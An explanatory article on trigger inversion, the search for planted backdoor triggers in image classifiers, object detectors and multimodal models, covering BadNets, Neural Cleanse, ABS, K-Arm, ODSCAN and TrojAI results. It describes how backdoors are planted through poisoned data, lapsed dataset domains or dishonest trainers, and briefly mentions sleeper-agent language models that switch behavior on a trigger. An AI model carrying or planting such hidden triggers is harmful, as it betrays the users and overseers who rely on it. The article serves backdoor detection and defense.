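# Finding planted triggers in multimodal models by optimizing their inputs

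## Backdoors, triggers and the idea of searching for them

A backdoor is behavior that someone plants in a machine learning model during training and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, the trigger. Without the trigger, the model works as its user expects. Some researchers call a backdoor a "trojan". Trigger inversion is a way to check a model for backdoors by using optimization to search for an input change that makes the model produce one particular output across many different inputs. If a small change does this, it may be the trigger, or something close enough to set off the same behavior.

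Research on backdoors in neural networks began in 2017 and at first dealt mainly with image classifiers. Later work extended it to text, audio and models that combine images with text. From 2020, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a research agency of the U.S. intelligence community, ran the TrojAI program to develop ways to detect backdoors. In the program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (January 2026) wrote that hidden triggers were not yet appearing in real-world use, but that their absence did not guarantee safety.

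### A stop sign with a yellow square

The standard example comes from *BadNets* by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017). They took an existing network design that finds traffic signs in photographs and sorts them into three classes: stop signs, speed limit signs and warning signs. Their training set held 8,612 images of U.S. signs. They copied some of the stop sign images, added a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note to the bottom of the sign in each copy, and labeled the copies "speed limit." Then they trained the network on both the original and altered images.

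The resulting network classified 90.3% of stop signs bearing the square as speed limit signs. Gu and colleagues also tested it outside the dataset by photographing a stop sign near their office with a Post-it note stuck on it. The network labeled the sign a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. The yellow square is the planted trigger, and "speed limit" is the target, the output the attacker wants. The researchers also found groups of neurons in the network's last convolutional layer that were active only when the trigger was in the image.

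Ordinary testing misses the backdoor because the test photographs have no yellow squares on them. On clean images, the backdoored network averaged 89.3% accuracy, against 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor. Accuracy on speed limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, while accuracy on warning signs rose. Someone who had a backdoor-free network trained on the same data might notice the drop, but a user who pays someone else to do the training usually has no such network for comparison.

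More testing of the same kind would not help much. Wang, Yao and colleagues point out in *Neural Cleanse*, an early trigger inversion method, that nobody can test a neural network exhaustively. Even a color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible values. A tester who does not know about the yellow square has no particular reason to try one.

### How the backdoor gets in

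A dishonest supplier can plant a backdoor in a model. In the scenario Gu and colleagues describe, a user specifies the network and sends the training data to an outside trainer, who returns the weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The trainer can produce these weights in any way, including by adding images, changing labels, altering the training settings or setting weights by hand. The user accepts the model if its accuracy on a private set of test images reaches an agreed level.

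A user who downloads a ready-made model and adapts it to a new task runs a similar risk. Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers of a backdoored U.S. sign network to recognize Swedish signs. The adapted network scored 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% when the trigger was present, so the retraining did not remove the backdoor.

The other route is poisoned data, where the trainer is honest but an attacker supplies some of the examples. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, call this partial control because the attacker influences the data but not the training procedure. The attacker might post altered images online and wait for someone to collect them. Reese and colleagues describe a more targeted version. Large datasets are sometimes spread over many web servers, and when some of the domain names lapse, an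 attacker can buy one and replace the files that trainers still download from it.

An attacker may not need to poison many files. Guo and colleagues report a face recognition attack that used black-framed glasses as the trigger and succeeded more than 90% of the time with about one poisoned image in 10,000. Mislabeled images are easy to spot if anyone checks, so some attackers add the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class and leave the labels correct.

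Besides these two routes, *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) lists tampered software libraries, training shared among several parties, and changes to a model after deployment.

### Where a defender can look

A defender could intervene at three points. Whoever trains the sign classifier can filter out training images of stop signs that have the wrong label or an odd sticker. Whoever operates it can reject incoming photographs that seem to carry a trigger. In model-level detection, the subject here, a defender checks a delivered model for a backdoor before anyone relies on it. Reese and colleagues explain that TrojAI concentrated on this task because organizations often get models from vendors or public repositories and cannot see how they were trained.

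In the usual setting, the defender has white-box access, meaning they have the model's weights and can compute anything from them. (With black-box access, the defender can only submit inputs and observe outputs.) The defender also has some clean, correctly labeled inputs and enough computing power to run the model many times, but does not know the trigger, the target or even whether there is a backdoor. Wang's slides on *Neural Cleanse* add that the defender has none of the attacker's poisoned samples.

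Trigger inversion is one way to use this position, and looking for statistical oddities in the weights is another. Weight analysis is fast, but it needs a collection of clean and backdoored models to learn from, and it yields only a probability that a model is backdoored. Inversion takes much more computation but produces a candidate trigger that someone can inspect and test. Reese and colleagues judged inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in TrojAI's competitive rounds.

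### Optimizing an input instead of a model

A classifier $f_\theta$ takes an image $x$ and gives a probability for each class, where $\theta$ stands for the weights. A loss $L(f_\theta(x), y)$ is a number that grows as the model gives class $y$ a lower probability. Training keeps the images and labels fixed and changes the weights, a small step at a time:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L(f_\theta(x), y)$$

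The gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ is a list of slopes, one per weight, and $\eta$ is the step size. The same calculation also works the other way around, with the weights fixed and the image free to change:

$$x \leftarrow x - \eta \, \nabla_x L(f_\theta(x), t)$$

Now each color value of each pixel has its own slope, which is the rate at which the loss for class $t$ would change if that value went up slightly. If we start from a photograph of a stop sign and set $t$ to "speed limit," repeated steps change the picture to raise the probability of "speed limit," while the model stays fixed.

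For a single photograph this usually succeeds, often with a change too faint to see, and it succeeds on clean models too. The result is an adversarial example, which is no evidence of a backdoor. Trigger inversion therefore sets a harder task. It looks for one change $\delta$ that works on many images at once and is also small:

$$\min_\delta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(f_\theta(x_i \oplus \delta), t) + \lambda \cdot \text{size}(\delta)$$

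Here $\oplus$ means applying the change $\delta$ to the image, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to the size of $\delta$. If the $x_i$ are stop signs and $t$ is "speed limit", the hope is that $\delta$ will converge to something like a yellow square. Images suit this kind of search because gradients can be computed all the way back to the pixels, which can be adjusted in small steps. Text is made of discrete tokens, so the search can't change a word by a small amount.

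### Measuring triggers and detectors

The attack success rate measures a trigger. It is the share of inputs that yield the target once that trigger is added. Hwang and Seok (2026), in *What Response Marginals Miss*, write it for a candidate trigger $z$ as

$$g_f(z) = \Pr[f(T_z(X)) = t]$$

where $T_z$ is the operation that adds the trigger and $X$ is a random input whose true class is not $t$. In the sign example the attacker wanted to affect stop signs only, so the 90.3% is a share of stop signs.

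A detector's AUC is the chance that it scores a random backdoored model above a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Computing it requires a collection of models, and TrojAI's evaluators built 19,264, about half with backdoors. The program first used cross-entropy, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Reese and colleagues recount that teams then spent significant time adjusting their probabilities to improve that score, and the program switched to AUC. Because AUC only measures ranking, someone checking a single model still needs a threshold score above which to reject it.

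### Models that take images and text

A contrastive image-text model has an image encoder and a text encoder, which output vectors of the same length. Training on captioned images pulls the vectors of matching pairs together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. OpenAI's CLIP is the best-known example. To classify a photograph, the user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a stop sign," and picks the caption whose vector is closest to the image's, so the list of classes is not built into the model. A backdoor could move the vector of any image with a yellow square close to that of the caption for a speed limit sign. *InverTune* (2025) describes a trigger search that works directly in CLIP's shared vector space.

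A large vision-language model writes text about an image and typically has three parts. An image encoder, often taken from a contrastive model, turns the image into a series of feature vectors. A projector, usually a small network, converts these vectors into the form the language model uses for its own tokens. The language model then processes them together with the user's written question and produces an answer one token at a time. The attacker's target can now be a phrase, a false description or a general kind of behavior. Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, developed attacks on these models that do not require the original training data. The attacks are aimed at tasks such as captioning images and answering questions about them.

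### The argument in five premises

The case for trigger inversion rests on five premises. If one of the first three fails, the search can miss a real backdoor.

1. The target can be named or listed. An optimizer needs something to aim at. The sign classifier has three classes, so the defender can run three searches, one for each. A model that writes free text has no such list.

2. The planted trigger lies within the family of changes that the search covers, and counts as small there. Wang and colleagues reason that if a trigger sends every input to the target class, then the smallest change that does so cannot be larger than the trigger. That much is true by definition, as long as the trigger belongs to the family. But how useful it is depends on how one measures size. A sticker covers few pixels, while a slight warp of the whole image can be nearly invisible to a person and still alter most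 of them. Some triggers are not patterns at all, as with the "sleeper agents," language models whose behavior changes when the prompt indicates a certain year.

3. The optimizer can reach it. That a small trigger exists does not mean that gradient descent will find it. The search follows local slopes from wherever it starts, and it can stall or settle on something worse. An empty result means little unless there is reason to think the search would have found a trigger had there been one.

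4. Clean models have no equally small trigger. If they do, the defender will accuse honest suppliers. Gao and colleagues describe universal adversarial patches, which force errors on many inputs in models that nobody tampered with, and liken them to a "ghost" backdoor. They expect a planted trigger to have a much higher attack success rate, but only "usually." Wang and colleagues get around the lack of a clean model by comparing classes within the suspect one, on the expectation that the target class will need a far smaller change than any other. With three classes of sign, that leaves two for comparison.

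5. The result can be interpreted. Hwang and Seok study what they call functional recovery, where a search succeeds if it finds any trigger whose attack success rate reaches a set threshold. By that standard a search can succeed without ever producing a yellow square. This may be enough for a user who only wants to know whether the model is safe to deploy. It is not enough to show that somebody tampered with the model, or to know which stickers to look for on real signs.

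## How trigger inversion works on an image classifier

Neural Cleanse, by Wang and colleagues, searches for the smallest patch that makes the classifier predict each class, then compares the patches across classes. Many later methods for images keep this kind of search but try to spend less time on classes that turn out to have no planted trigger.

### The mask and the pattern

Two arrays of numbers describe a patch. The pattern $\Delta$ holds a color for every pixel of the image. The mask $m$ holds one number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which sets how much of the pattern shows. Together they change an image $x$ into

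$$A(x, m, \Delta) = (1 - m)\cdot x + m \cdot \Delta$$

with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. Where the mask is 1, the pattern replaces the photograph. Where it is 0, the photograph stays as it was, and a value of 0.3 gives a blend. For the yellow square on the stop sign, the mask is 1 inside the square and 0 everywhere else. A sticker needs only zeros and ones, but the search allows values in between because gradient descent works by small changes.

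For a class $t$ and clean images $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the search then solves

$$\min_{m,\Delta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(A(x_k, m, \Delta)), t\big) + \lambda \, \lVert m \rVert_1$$

The first term is the classification loss on the patched images. The second measures the size of the change by the L1 norm of the mask, which is the sum of its values. For a solid sticker, the norm equals the number of pixels it covers, so a 4 by 4 square has a norm of 16.

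Only the mask counts toward the size, so a small sticker has a low norm however bright its colors are. A faint tint over a whole 32-by-32 image, with every mask value at 0.1, has a norm of about 102, more than six times the norm of one of those squares, even if nobody would notice it.

If $\lambda$ is too low, the patch grows larger than necessary, and if it is too high, the patch shrinks until it stops working. Wang and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ during the search so that the patch still makes the model classify more than 99% of the clean images as $t$. The search produces one patch and one norm for each class, and the classes can be compared because every patch has to meet the same threshold.

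### Comparing the classes

Suppose a classifier has ten classes, and the ten searches end with mask norms of 92, 98, 101, 88, 105, 95, 110, 99, 103 and 12.

The median norm is 98.5. The distances from it, in the same order, are 6.5, 0.5, 2.5, 10.5, 6.5, 3.5, 11.5, 0.5, 4.5 and 86.5. The median of those distances is 5.5, and statisticians call this number the median absolute deviation, or MAD. Multiplying it by 1.4826 gives about 8.15. The constant is there because, for normally distributed numbers, the MAD times 1.4826 equals the standard deviation. The anomaly index of a class with norm $s$ is then

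$$\text{anomaly index} = \frac{|s - \text{median}|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

For the tenth class, this is 86.5 divided by 8.15, or about 10.6. Wang and colleagues flag a class if its index is above 2 and its norm is below the median, so they would reject this model and name the tenth class as the target. No other class comes close. The class with a norm of 88 has an index of 1.3.

The mean and standard deviation would do worse here. The norm of 12 pulls the mean down to 90.3 and inflates the standard deviation to 28.2, which puts the tenth class only 2.8 standard deviations from the mean. Among ten numbers, no value can lie more than 2.85 standard deviations from the mean, however extreme it is.

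Medians are unreliable when there are too few classes. Take another invented example, a sign classifier with three classes whose norms are 60, 105 and 12. The median is 60 and the MAD is 45, so the class with a norm of 12 gets an index of 0.7 and is not flagged, although its patch is a fifth the size of the next smallest. If the two clean classes had norms of 95 and 105, the same class would get an index of 5.6 and be flagged.

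The threshold of 2 can also produce frequent false alarms. If the mask norms of a clean model followed a normal distribution, each class would have about a 2.3% chance of falling far enough below the median to be flagged. With ten classes, that means roughly one false alarm in every five clean models. Real mask norms can't be negative and may not be normally distributed, so the actual rate has to be measured experimentally.

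### What the test caught and missed

Wang and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on six backdoored models and their clean counterparts. They planted four of the backdoors themselves by poisoning training data, as in BadNets. The other two, Trojan Square and Trojan Watermark, are face recognition models that other researchers backdoored using triggers designed to excite particular neurons. All six backdoored models had an anomaly index above 3, and all the clean models scored below 2.

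| Model | Classes | Norm of planted trigger | Norm of recovered trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10 | 16 | 12.0 |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 43 | 16 | 14.7 |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 25 | 22.8 |
| PubFig (faces) | 65 | 576 | 171.1 |
| Trojan Square (faces) | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| Trojan Watermark (faces) | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.2 |

The recovered trigger was always smaller than the planted one, as expected from a search for the smallest working patch. In the first four models, it also appeared in the same place as the planted one. In the two Trojan models, it was elsewhere in the image and looked different, but had the same effect.

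In four of the six models, the test flagged only the true target. It also flagged 23 classes the attacker had not targeted in the backdoored YouTube Face model, and one such class in Trojan Square. Wang and colleagues do not consider this a serious problem, because it really is easier to make the model output those classes than the others, but the extra flags would mislead anyone trying to work out which class the attacker had targeted.

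Larger triggers are harder to detect. Wang and colleagues enlarged a white square on the traffic sign model, and once it exceeded 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image, the target's norm could no longer be distinguished from those of the clean classes. Larger triggers can usually be detected in models with more classes, because forcing an image into a clean class then takes a larger patch. They could detect triggers covering 39% of the image on YouTube Face, but only 18% on the ten handwritten digits.

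An attacker can also plant many backdoors at once. When more than 8 of the 43 traffic sign classes had their own trigger, the outlier test became unreliable because small norms were no longer unusual. The searches still recovered the correct trigger for every target.

Neural Cleanse would have trouble with the original stop sign attack for a different reason. It looks for a patch that works on images from every class, but that attack's trigger was meant to affect only stop signs. Wang and colleagues suggest searching each pair of classes separately, for example by using only images of stop signs to look for a patch that produces "speed limit." This worked when they tried it on handwritten digits, but it multiplies the number of searches.

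### The cost of searching every class

On the YouTube Face model, one search took 14.6 seconds on average, and all 1,283 searches took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor. For the larger Trojan models, a full scan could take up to 17 days. Searching every pair of classes in YouTube Face would require more than 1.6 million searches and take about nine months at the same speed.

Wang and colleagues noticed that after about ten iterations, the hundred classes with the smallest masks mostly stayed the same. They therefore stopped all the searches early and finished only the ones for those hundred classes, plus another hundred chosen at random to estimate the spread of mask sizes. This cut the time to 1.3 hours, and the test still found the target class.

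The shortcut of keeping only the most promising classes after a few optimization steps fails if the target class's patch shrinks slowly at first. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a model with 14 classes in which the target's patch was still larger than most of the others after ten steps. A defender who kept only the five most promising classes would have discarded the target. Across four rounds of TrojAI models, early selection was correct for only 58% of the models.

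### Starting from the neurons

Gu and colleagues found neurons in their sign classifier that were active only when the yellow square was present. *ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) starts from such neurons and then looks for the trigger. Its name is short for "artificial brain stimulation," after the practice of applying a current to part of a brain and observing the effect.

ABS runs the model on a clean image and records the activation of each neuron in a layer. It then varies one neuron while holding the others at their recorded values, and tracks the score of every class. In Liu and colleagues' illustration, a neuron has a value of 20 on a normal photograph, and raising it to 70 increases the score for "car" from 0.1 to 1.2. An ordinary neuron may do this on only some images, but one that carries a backdoor should do it on all of them, because the trigger has to override the rest of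 the picture. So ABS takes each class's smallest score increase across all the images, and ranks neurons by the gap between the class with the largest such increase and the runner-up. A neuron that responds to a feature two classes share will raise both scores and so rank lower.

ABS then searches for a patch for each of the ten highest-ranked neurons. The search again uses a mask and a pattern, but its goal is to raise that neuron's activity without changing the activity of the rest of the layer. This usually fails for a neuron unrelated to a trigger, because neighboring neurons react to the same parts of the image. If a patch succeeds, ABS tests it on images that the search did not use.

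Liu and colleagues scanned 177 backdoored and 144 clean models, using one clean image per class. The patches recovered from backdoored models had attack success rates between 77% and 100%. The rates for most clean models were far lower, but a few reached 80%. Those few models were trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of objects and animals, and their patches were natural triggers, some of which resembled deer antlers.

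On the CIFAR-10 models, Neural Cleanse detected 60% to 73% of the patch and perturbation backdoors when it had all 50,000 training images, and at most 27% when it had ten. Liu and colleagues report that the triggers ABS recovered had an average success rate of 98% or more, which isn't quite the same measure as the share of models Neural Cleanse detected. Most of the triggers also covered about 6% of the image. In one of their CIFAR-10 tests, Neural Cleanse caught every backdoor whose trigger covered 4% or less.

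ABS's running time depends more on the number of neurons than on the number of classes. For one deep network with ten classes, ABS took 1,270 seconds and Neural Cleanse took 1,370. For the same design with 43 classes, ABS took 1,580 seconds and Neural Cleanse took 50,400.

Liu and colleagues also scanned 30 models downloaded from a public collection, which they knew nothing about. In one, which estimates a person's age, they found a patch that put 88% of test photographs in the 25-to-32 bracket. The best patches for the other 14 age models had success rates between 11% and 57%. Liu and colleagues called the model suspicious "or at least faulty." This kind of evidence can't support a much stronger conclusion without information about how the model was trained.

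ABS's weak point is its assumption that one neuron is enough to set off the backdoor and that this neuron will rank near the top. In one TrojAI model that Shen and colleagues examined, the neuron that mattered ranked 134th, so ABS never tried it. In the four TrojAI rounds they tested, ABS judged between 62% and 79% of the models correctly, well below its results on the models its developers had collected.

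### Choosing which class to search next

K-Arm, Shen and colleagues' own method, returns to searching class by class but repeatedly changes which classes it spends time on. The name comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must divide a limited number of coins among slot machines with unknown payouts. A gambler who plays only the machine that has paid best so far may miss a better one.

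Here each "arm" is a possible backdoor. A model with $N$ classes has $N$ arms for triggers that work on every image and $N(N-1)$ for triggers that work on one class only, which makes $N^2$ in total. The program first gives every arm two short rounds of optimization. A round ends when the search finds a smaller patch that still works on more than 99% of the images, or when it runs out of time. After this warm-up, the program picks one arm at a time. With probability 0.3 it picks at random, and otherwise it takes the arm with the highest score, which is in essence

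$$\text{score} = \frac{s_1 - s}{\tau} + \frac{\beta}{s}$$

where $s_1$ is the size of the first working patch for that arm, $s$ is its current size, $\tau$ is the time spent on it so far and $\beta$ is a constant. Early on, the first term dominates and favors patches that are shrinking fast. Later the shrinking slows down, and the second term favors patches that are already small.

The rate of shrinking matters because patch size alone is misleading early in the search. A clean class's patch often becomes small quickly and then stops shrinking, while the target's patch may start large and keep shrinking. Shen and colleagues followed 100 backdoored models from each of the four rounds. After the warm-up, the true target had the smallest patch in only 60% to 70% of them. By the end, it had the smallest patch in around 90%.

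Two additions to trigger inversion make a large difference. The first rules out unlikely target classes before the search. Poisoned training images still contain the stop signs or faces they started with, so the model learns to associate those ordinary features slightly with the target class and tends to score that class high even on clean images. K-Arm drops classes that don't show this tendency, which left about 20 of the 1,000 classes when searching for universal triggers on ImageNet models. The second addition compares both directions for a pair of classes. If a small patch turns class A into class B and another small patch turns B into A, the two classes probably just look alike, since a backdoor normally makes only one direction easy.

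In TrojAI's second round, Neural Cleanse needed more than 30,000 seconds per model. Basic K-Arm took 1,957 seconds, and its two additions cut that to 341 and raised its AUC from 0.77 to 0.89. Reese and colleagues put the overall saving at 62% to 99% of the scanning time of ABS and Neural Cleanse. In the first round, where Neural Cleanse did finish, K-Arm searched less but had a higher AUC, 0.90 compared with 0.73. Shen and colleagues attribute this to exhaustive search spending a long time on clean classes and, with enough time, finding small patches for those too.

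K-Arm also drops the anomaly index. It classifies a model as backdoored if its smallest patch has a norm below a fixed value, which Shen and colleagues set at 300 for every TrojAI model. This avoids the problem with small numbers of classes, but it requires knowing what patch size is suspicious for the kind of model being tested.

### Object detectors

An image classifier gives each picture one label. An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and labels it, so a trigger can do more than change a label. It can make a pedestrian disappear from the detector's output, produce an object that isn't there or shift a box to the side. A detector also generates thousands of candidate boxes for each image. SSD, a common design, produces 8,732 and keeps about eight after removing weak and duplicate boxes.

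*ODSCAN* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2024) makes the search manageable in two ways. First, it only tries positions near existing objects, because a trigger rarely affects an object far away. Second, it treats a shifted box as a classification problem. When a box appears to move, the model has relabeled the original box as background, which hides it, and given an object label to a previously hidden candidate box nearby. Both changes are misclassifications, so the search can use an ordinary classification loss.

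ODSCAN first selects the pairs of classes that seem most likely to be involved in the attack. It then optimizes a patch that pushes all the candidate boxes toward the target label, and after a few steps keeps only the boxes that respond strongly. It also restricts the patch to polygons, because attackers can train a detector to respond only to one exact trigger, so a shapeless blob of about the right color may have no effect.

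This precision makes the final decision harder. Reese and colleagues report that, even with these refinements, recovered triggers often had attack success rates of only 50% to 70%, while patches for clean detectors could exceed 50%. ODSCAN therefore also uses the model's confidence in the boxes that changed.

Cheng and colleagues tested ODSCAN on 594 TrojAI models, 304 clean and 290 backdoored, with four network designs and six kinds of backdoor. Its average detection accuracy was 0.94, compared with 0.61 for methods adapted from image classifiers. TrojAI allowed ten minutes per model, but scanners such as ABS and Neural Cleanse needed 50 hours on average. In TrojAI's second object detection round, ODSCAN took about seven minutes per model and had an AUC of 0.926, while the next best entry had 0.763.

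### TrojAI's hidden models

Researchers who plant their own backdoors can unintentionally choose ones that suit their detector. In TrojAI, evaluators built the models and competing teams wrote the detectors. In each round, the evaluators gave the teams a labeled set of models to develop with, usually more than 1,000 in the early rounds, and kept a second, hidden set on their own server. Each team submitted a program that had to score every hidden model within a time limit. In the first four rounds, this meant scoring between 100 and 288 models in one or two days.

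The models in those rounds classified invented traffic signs placed on photographs of streets. The triggers were colored polygons or Instagram-style filters. Some worked on every class and others on one class only, and some had to sit at a particular spot on the sign. These are the AUC scores that Reese and colleagues list for teams using trigger inversion on images:

| Round | Purdue and UMass | SRI | Indiana |
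|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Image classification, August 2020 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Image classification, December 2020 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | – | 0.86 | – |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | – | – |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 | – | – |

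The Purdue team developed ABS, K-Arm and ODSCAN. The team's scores hardly changed over the first four rounds, although the models grew more complicated. Scores in image classification ranged from 0.61 to 0.93, depending heavily on the method. Indiana's entry in August 2020 had a cross-entropy of 6.19, whereas answering "50%" for every model would have given 0.69. The entry ranked models somewhat better than chance but gave its wrong answers with very high confidence.

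These scores probably overstate what a user could achieve with one downloaded model. The hidden models came from the same distribution as the labeled ones, so teams could tune their thresholds and settings on models similar to those in the test. SRI's method, for example, relies heavily on labeled models. It runs the search repeatedly to collect many different candidate triggers, penalizing patches that fall into scattered pieces, and then passes the triggers' shapes, colors and success rates to a second neural network that predicts whether the model has a backdoor. That network is trained on labeled models, and its accuracy rose by about 10% with every tenfold increase in their number. Someone checking a sign classifier from an unknown supplier doesn't have a thousand similar classifiers whose history is known.

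Weight analysis depends on labeled models even more, which is partly why Reese and colleagues rank inversion above it. They found that weight analysis worked best on small models. In large ones, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect statistically, and inversion overtook weight analysis as the program moved to bigger networks. The second object detection round fits this. It had only 185 labeled models, and the best AUC from weight analysis was 0.694. Cheng and colleagues note that the earlier detection round, with two network designs and one dataset, was easier for detectors trained on other models. Reese and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by quickly checking the weights first, then searching for triggers in whatever looks suspicious.

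Trigger inversion reached acceptable scores in a little more than half of TrojAI's rounds. It assumes that the trigger is consistent across inputs and small in the features the model uses. It needs careful tuning, and it has difficulty when several triggers share one target or when an attacker makes the trigger look like ordinary data. The TrojAI teams also had to do significant new work each time they moved a detector from images to another kind of input, such as text.

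## Planted, substitute and natural triggers

Suppose an attacker planted a yellow square as the trigger in the stop sign classifier, but a search finds a small blue triangle that makes the classifier label almost any stop sign "speed limit". The search led to a correct verdict on the model and achieved functional recovery, since the triangle works, but it did not recover the planted trigger.

A search can achieve one of these results without the others. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, found that Neural Cleanse and their own detector often caught backdoors in larger models but failed to reconstruct the exact trigger. On smaller models, Neural Cleanse often missed the backdoor, but its reconstructions were accurate when it did find one. A defender can also be right to reject a backdoored model, but only by luck. If the blue triangle works for reasons unrelated to the backdoor,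 the same kind of evidence could equally have led the defender to reject a clean model.

### Functional recovery and its cost

Hwang and Seok define functional recovery for a known target $t$ and a known set $Z$ of candidate triggers. With $g_f(z)$ as the attack success rate of candidate $z$ on model $f$, and a threshold $\tau$, the functional triggers are

$$F_\tau(f) = \{z \in Z : g_f(z) \ge \tau\}$$

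and a search succeeds if it returns any member of this set. A clean model can have functional triggers too, so finding one does not settle the verdict.

The simplest search draws $L$ candidates at random, tries each on $r$ fresh images and returns any that reaches the threshold. Let $\rho$ be the share of candidates that work, and suppose that no candidate's true success rate is within a margin $\eta$ of the threshold. If the threshold is 80% and the margin is 0.1, for example, every candidate works on at least 90% of images or on at most 70%. Hwang and Seok prove that

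$$\Pr[\text{failure}] \le (1-\rho)^L + 2Le^{-2r\eta^2}$$

The first term is the chance that none of the $L$ candidates works. The second covers the risk that some candidate looks better or worse than it is because the defender tried it on too few images. To keep the chance of failure below $\delta$, it is enough to take

$$L = \left\lceil \frac{1}{\rho}\ln\frac{2}{\delta} \right\rceil, \qquad r = \left\lceil \frac{1}{2\eta^2}\ln\frac{4L}{\delta} \right\rceil$$

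Suppose 1 candidate in 1,000 works, the margin is 0.1 and the defender accepts a 5% chance of failure. Then $1{,}000 \times \ln 40$ is 3,688.9, so the defender needs 3,689 candidates. For each candidate, $50 \times \ln 295{,}120$ is 629.8, so 630 images suffice, for a total of about 2.3 million queries. If 1 candidate in 10 worked, 37 candidates with 400 images each would suffice, for a total of 14,800 queries.

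These budgets are sufficient for random sampling, but a search that learns from earlier answers may need far fewer queries. We can't work out how many fewer from the attack success rates, as Hwang and Seok show with two invented families of models called FAST and SLOW.

In one version, the FAST and SLOW families each have 24 possible models and 24 candidate triggers. Each model has exactly one working trigger, which works on no other model in its family. The defender knows the whole family but not which model they have. A query applies one candidate trigger to a fixed image and returns the predicted class. Attack success rates are identical in the two families, and for any given query, the same number of models in each family return a given label. The families differ only in which models return which label.

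In FAST, sixteen of the models have four-digit binary numbers, and the wrong label returned by a failed trigger reveals one digit, so four queries identify the model and its trigger. In SLOW, each query can separate only one model from a group of eight, so the defender needs seven queries in the worst case. With 48 possible models, the minimums are 5 queries for FAST and 15 for SLOW, and the gap keeps widening as the families grow. If the defender learns only whether the model returned the target label, the gap disappears, and both 24-model families need 23 queries. Hwang and Seok also trained CIFAR-10 classifiers to behave like the models in these families, and all 6,048 responses they checked matched the design.

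The minimums of 4 and 7 queries apply to a defender who sees only labels. A white-box defender never needs more, because they can run the same queries, and might need fewer by using the weights and gradients. The result shows that two equally effective backdoors can differ in how hard they are to find, but it doesn't show that gradient search would be slower on SLOW.

Seeing which wrong label the model returned made little difference to one practical search for more ordinary backdoors. Hwang and Seok planted nine-pixel triggers in CIFAR-10 models and searched for any pattern with a success rate of at least 90%. The search found such a pattern in 37.5% of trials after 8,192 queries. After 32,768 queries, it had found a pattern in 89% of trials when it saw every label and 87% when it learned only whether the model returned the target label.

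### Why other triggers set off the same backdoor

A classifier first reduces an image to a shorter list of numbers, its features, and then a final layer turns the features into class scores. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, explain substitute triggers in terms of these features. They average the features of clean images and of the same images with the planted trigger, and take the direction from one average to the other:

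$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{trig}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{trig}} - \mu_{\text{clean}} \rVert}$$

In a backdoored model, moving the features along $d$ raises the target's score. Because the network represents a vast number of possible images with relatively few features, many different changes to the pixels can move the features in about the same way. Adding the yellow square is one such change, and adding a blue triangle could be another.

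Abad and colleagues tested the direction by shifting the features of 100 CIFAR-10 images without changing the images themselves. Shifting the features 60% as far as the planted trigger does raised the average probability of the target class from about 7% to about 90%, and the full shift raised it to nearly 100%. They then searched for changes to the images that moved the features in the same direction. With changes of at most 32 out of 255 to each color value, they got CIFAR-10 models with four kinds of backdoor to classify 92% to 100% of images as the target class.

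The second experiment is weaker evidence than it appears from those numbers, because Abad and colleagues optimized a separate change for every image, and even a clean model has adversarial examples of that kind. On one of their two network designs, they also ran an ordinary attack that ignored $d$, and it succeeded on 94% to 100% of images. Measuring how much of this success comes from the backdoor would require running the same attack on clean models. Neural Cleanse's result on the two Trojan face recognition models is better evidence for substitute triggers, because each misplaced patch it recovered worked on nearly all images.

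### When a substitute is good enough

A defender who finds a substitute trigger can reject the model, provided they can rule out that a clean model would have a similar one. Repairing the model is harder. A common method is unlearning, in which the defender adds the recovered trigger to clean images, keeps the correct labels and trains the model a little more on them. This should also disable the planted trigger if both triggers depend on the same features, but a defender who has never seen the planted trigger can't check whether it did.

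*Isolate Trigger* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that repair works better when the recovered trigger closely matches the planted one. It also shows that on face recognition models, Neural Cleanse reconstructed something like a face instead of the trigger. Unlearning that image would do little to remove the model's response to the planted trigger.

Unlearning the exact planted trigger may not remove a backdoor. When Abad and colleagues tried it, the planted trigger's success rate fell to about chance for most kinds of backdoor, but many of their substitute triggers still worked. Results were similar for two other repair methods on CIFAR-10 models, where the planted triggers' success rates fell to between 8% and 21%, while newly optimized substitutes succeeded on 63% to 87% of images. Some of these substitutes may be ordinary adversarial examples, which would exist even without a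 backdoor. Still, a defender who checks only that the old trigger has stopped working could miss what remains of the backdoor, so running a new search on the repaired model is safer.

Lukas and Kerschbaum's repair method doesn't need a trigger. It retrains the model to make its internal features as different as possible from those of a frozen copy, while keeping its accuracy on a small set of trusted images. It repaired every backdoor they planted by data poisoning, using trusted images equal to 1% of the training data on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on ImageNet, and lowered accuracy by at most 2%. It worked less well against attackers who could alter the weights directly.

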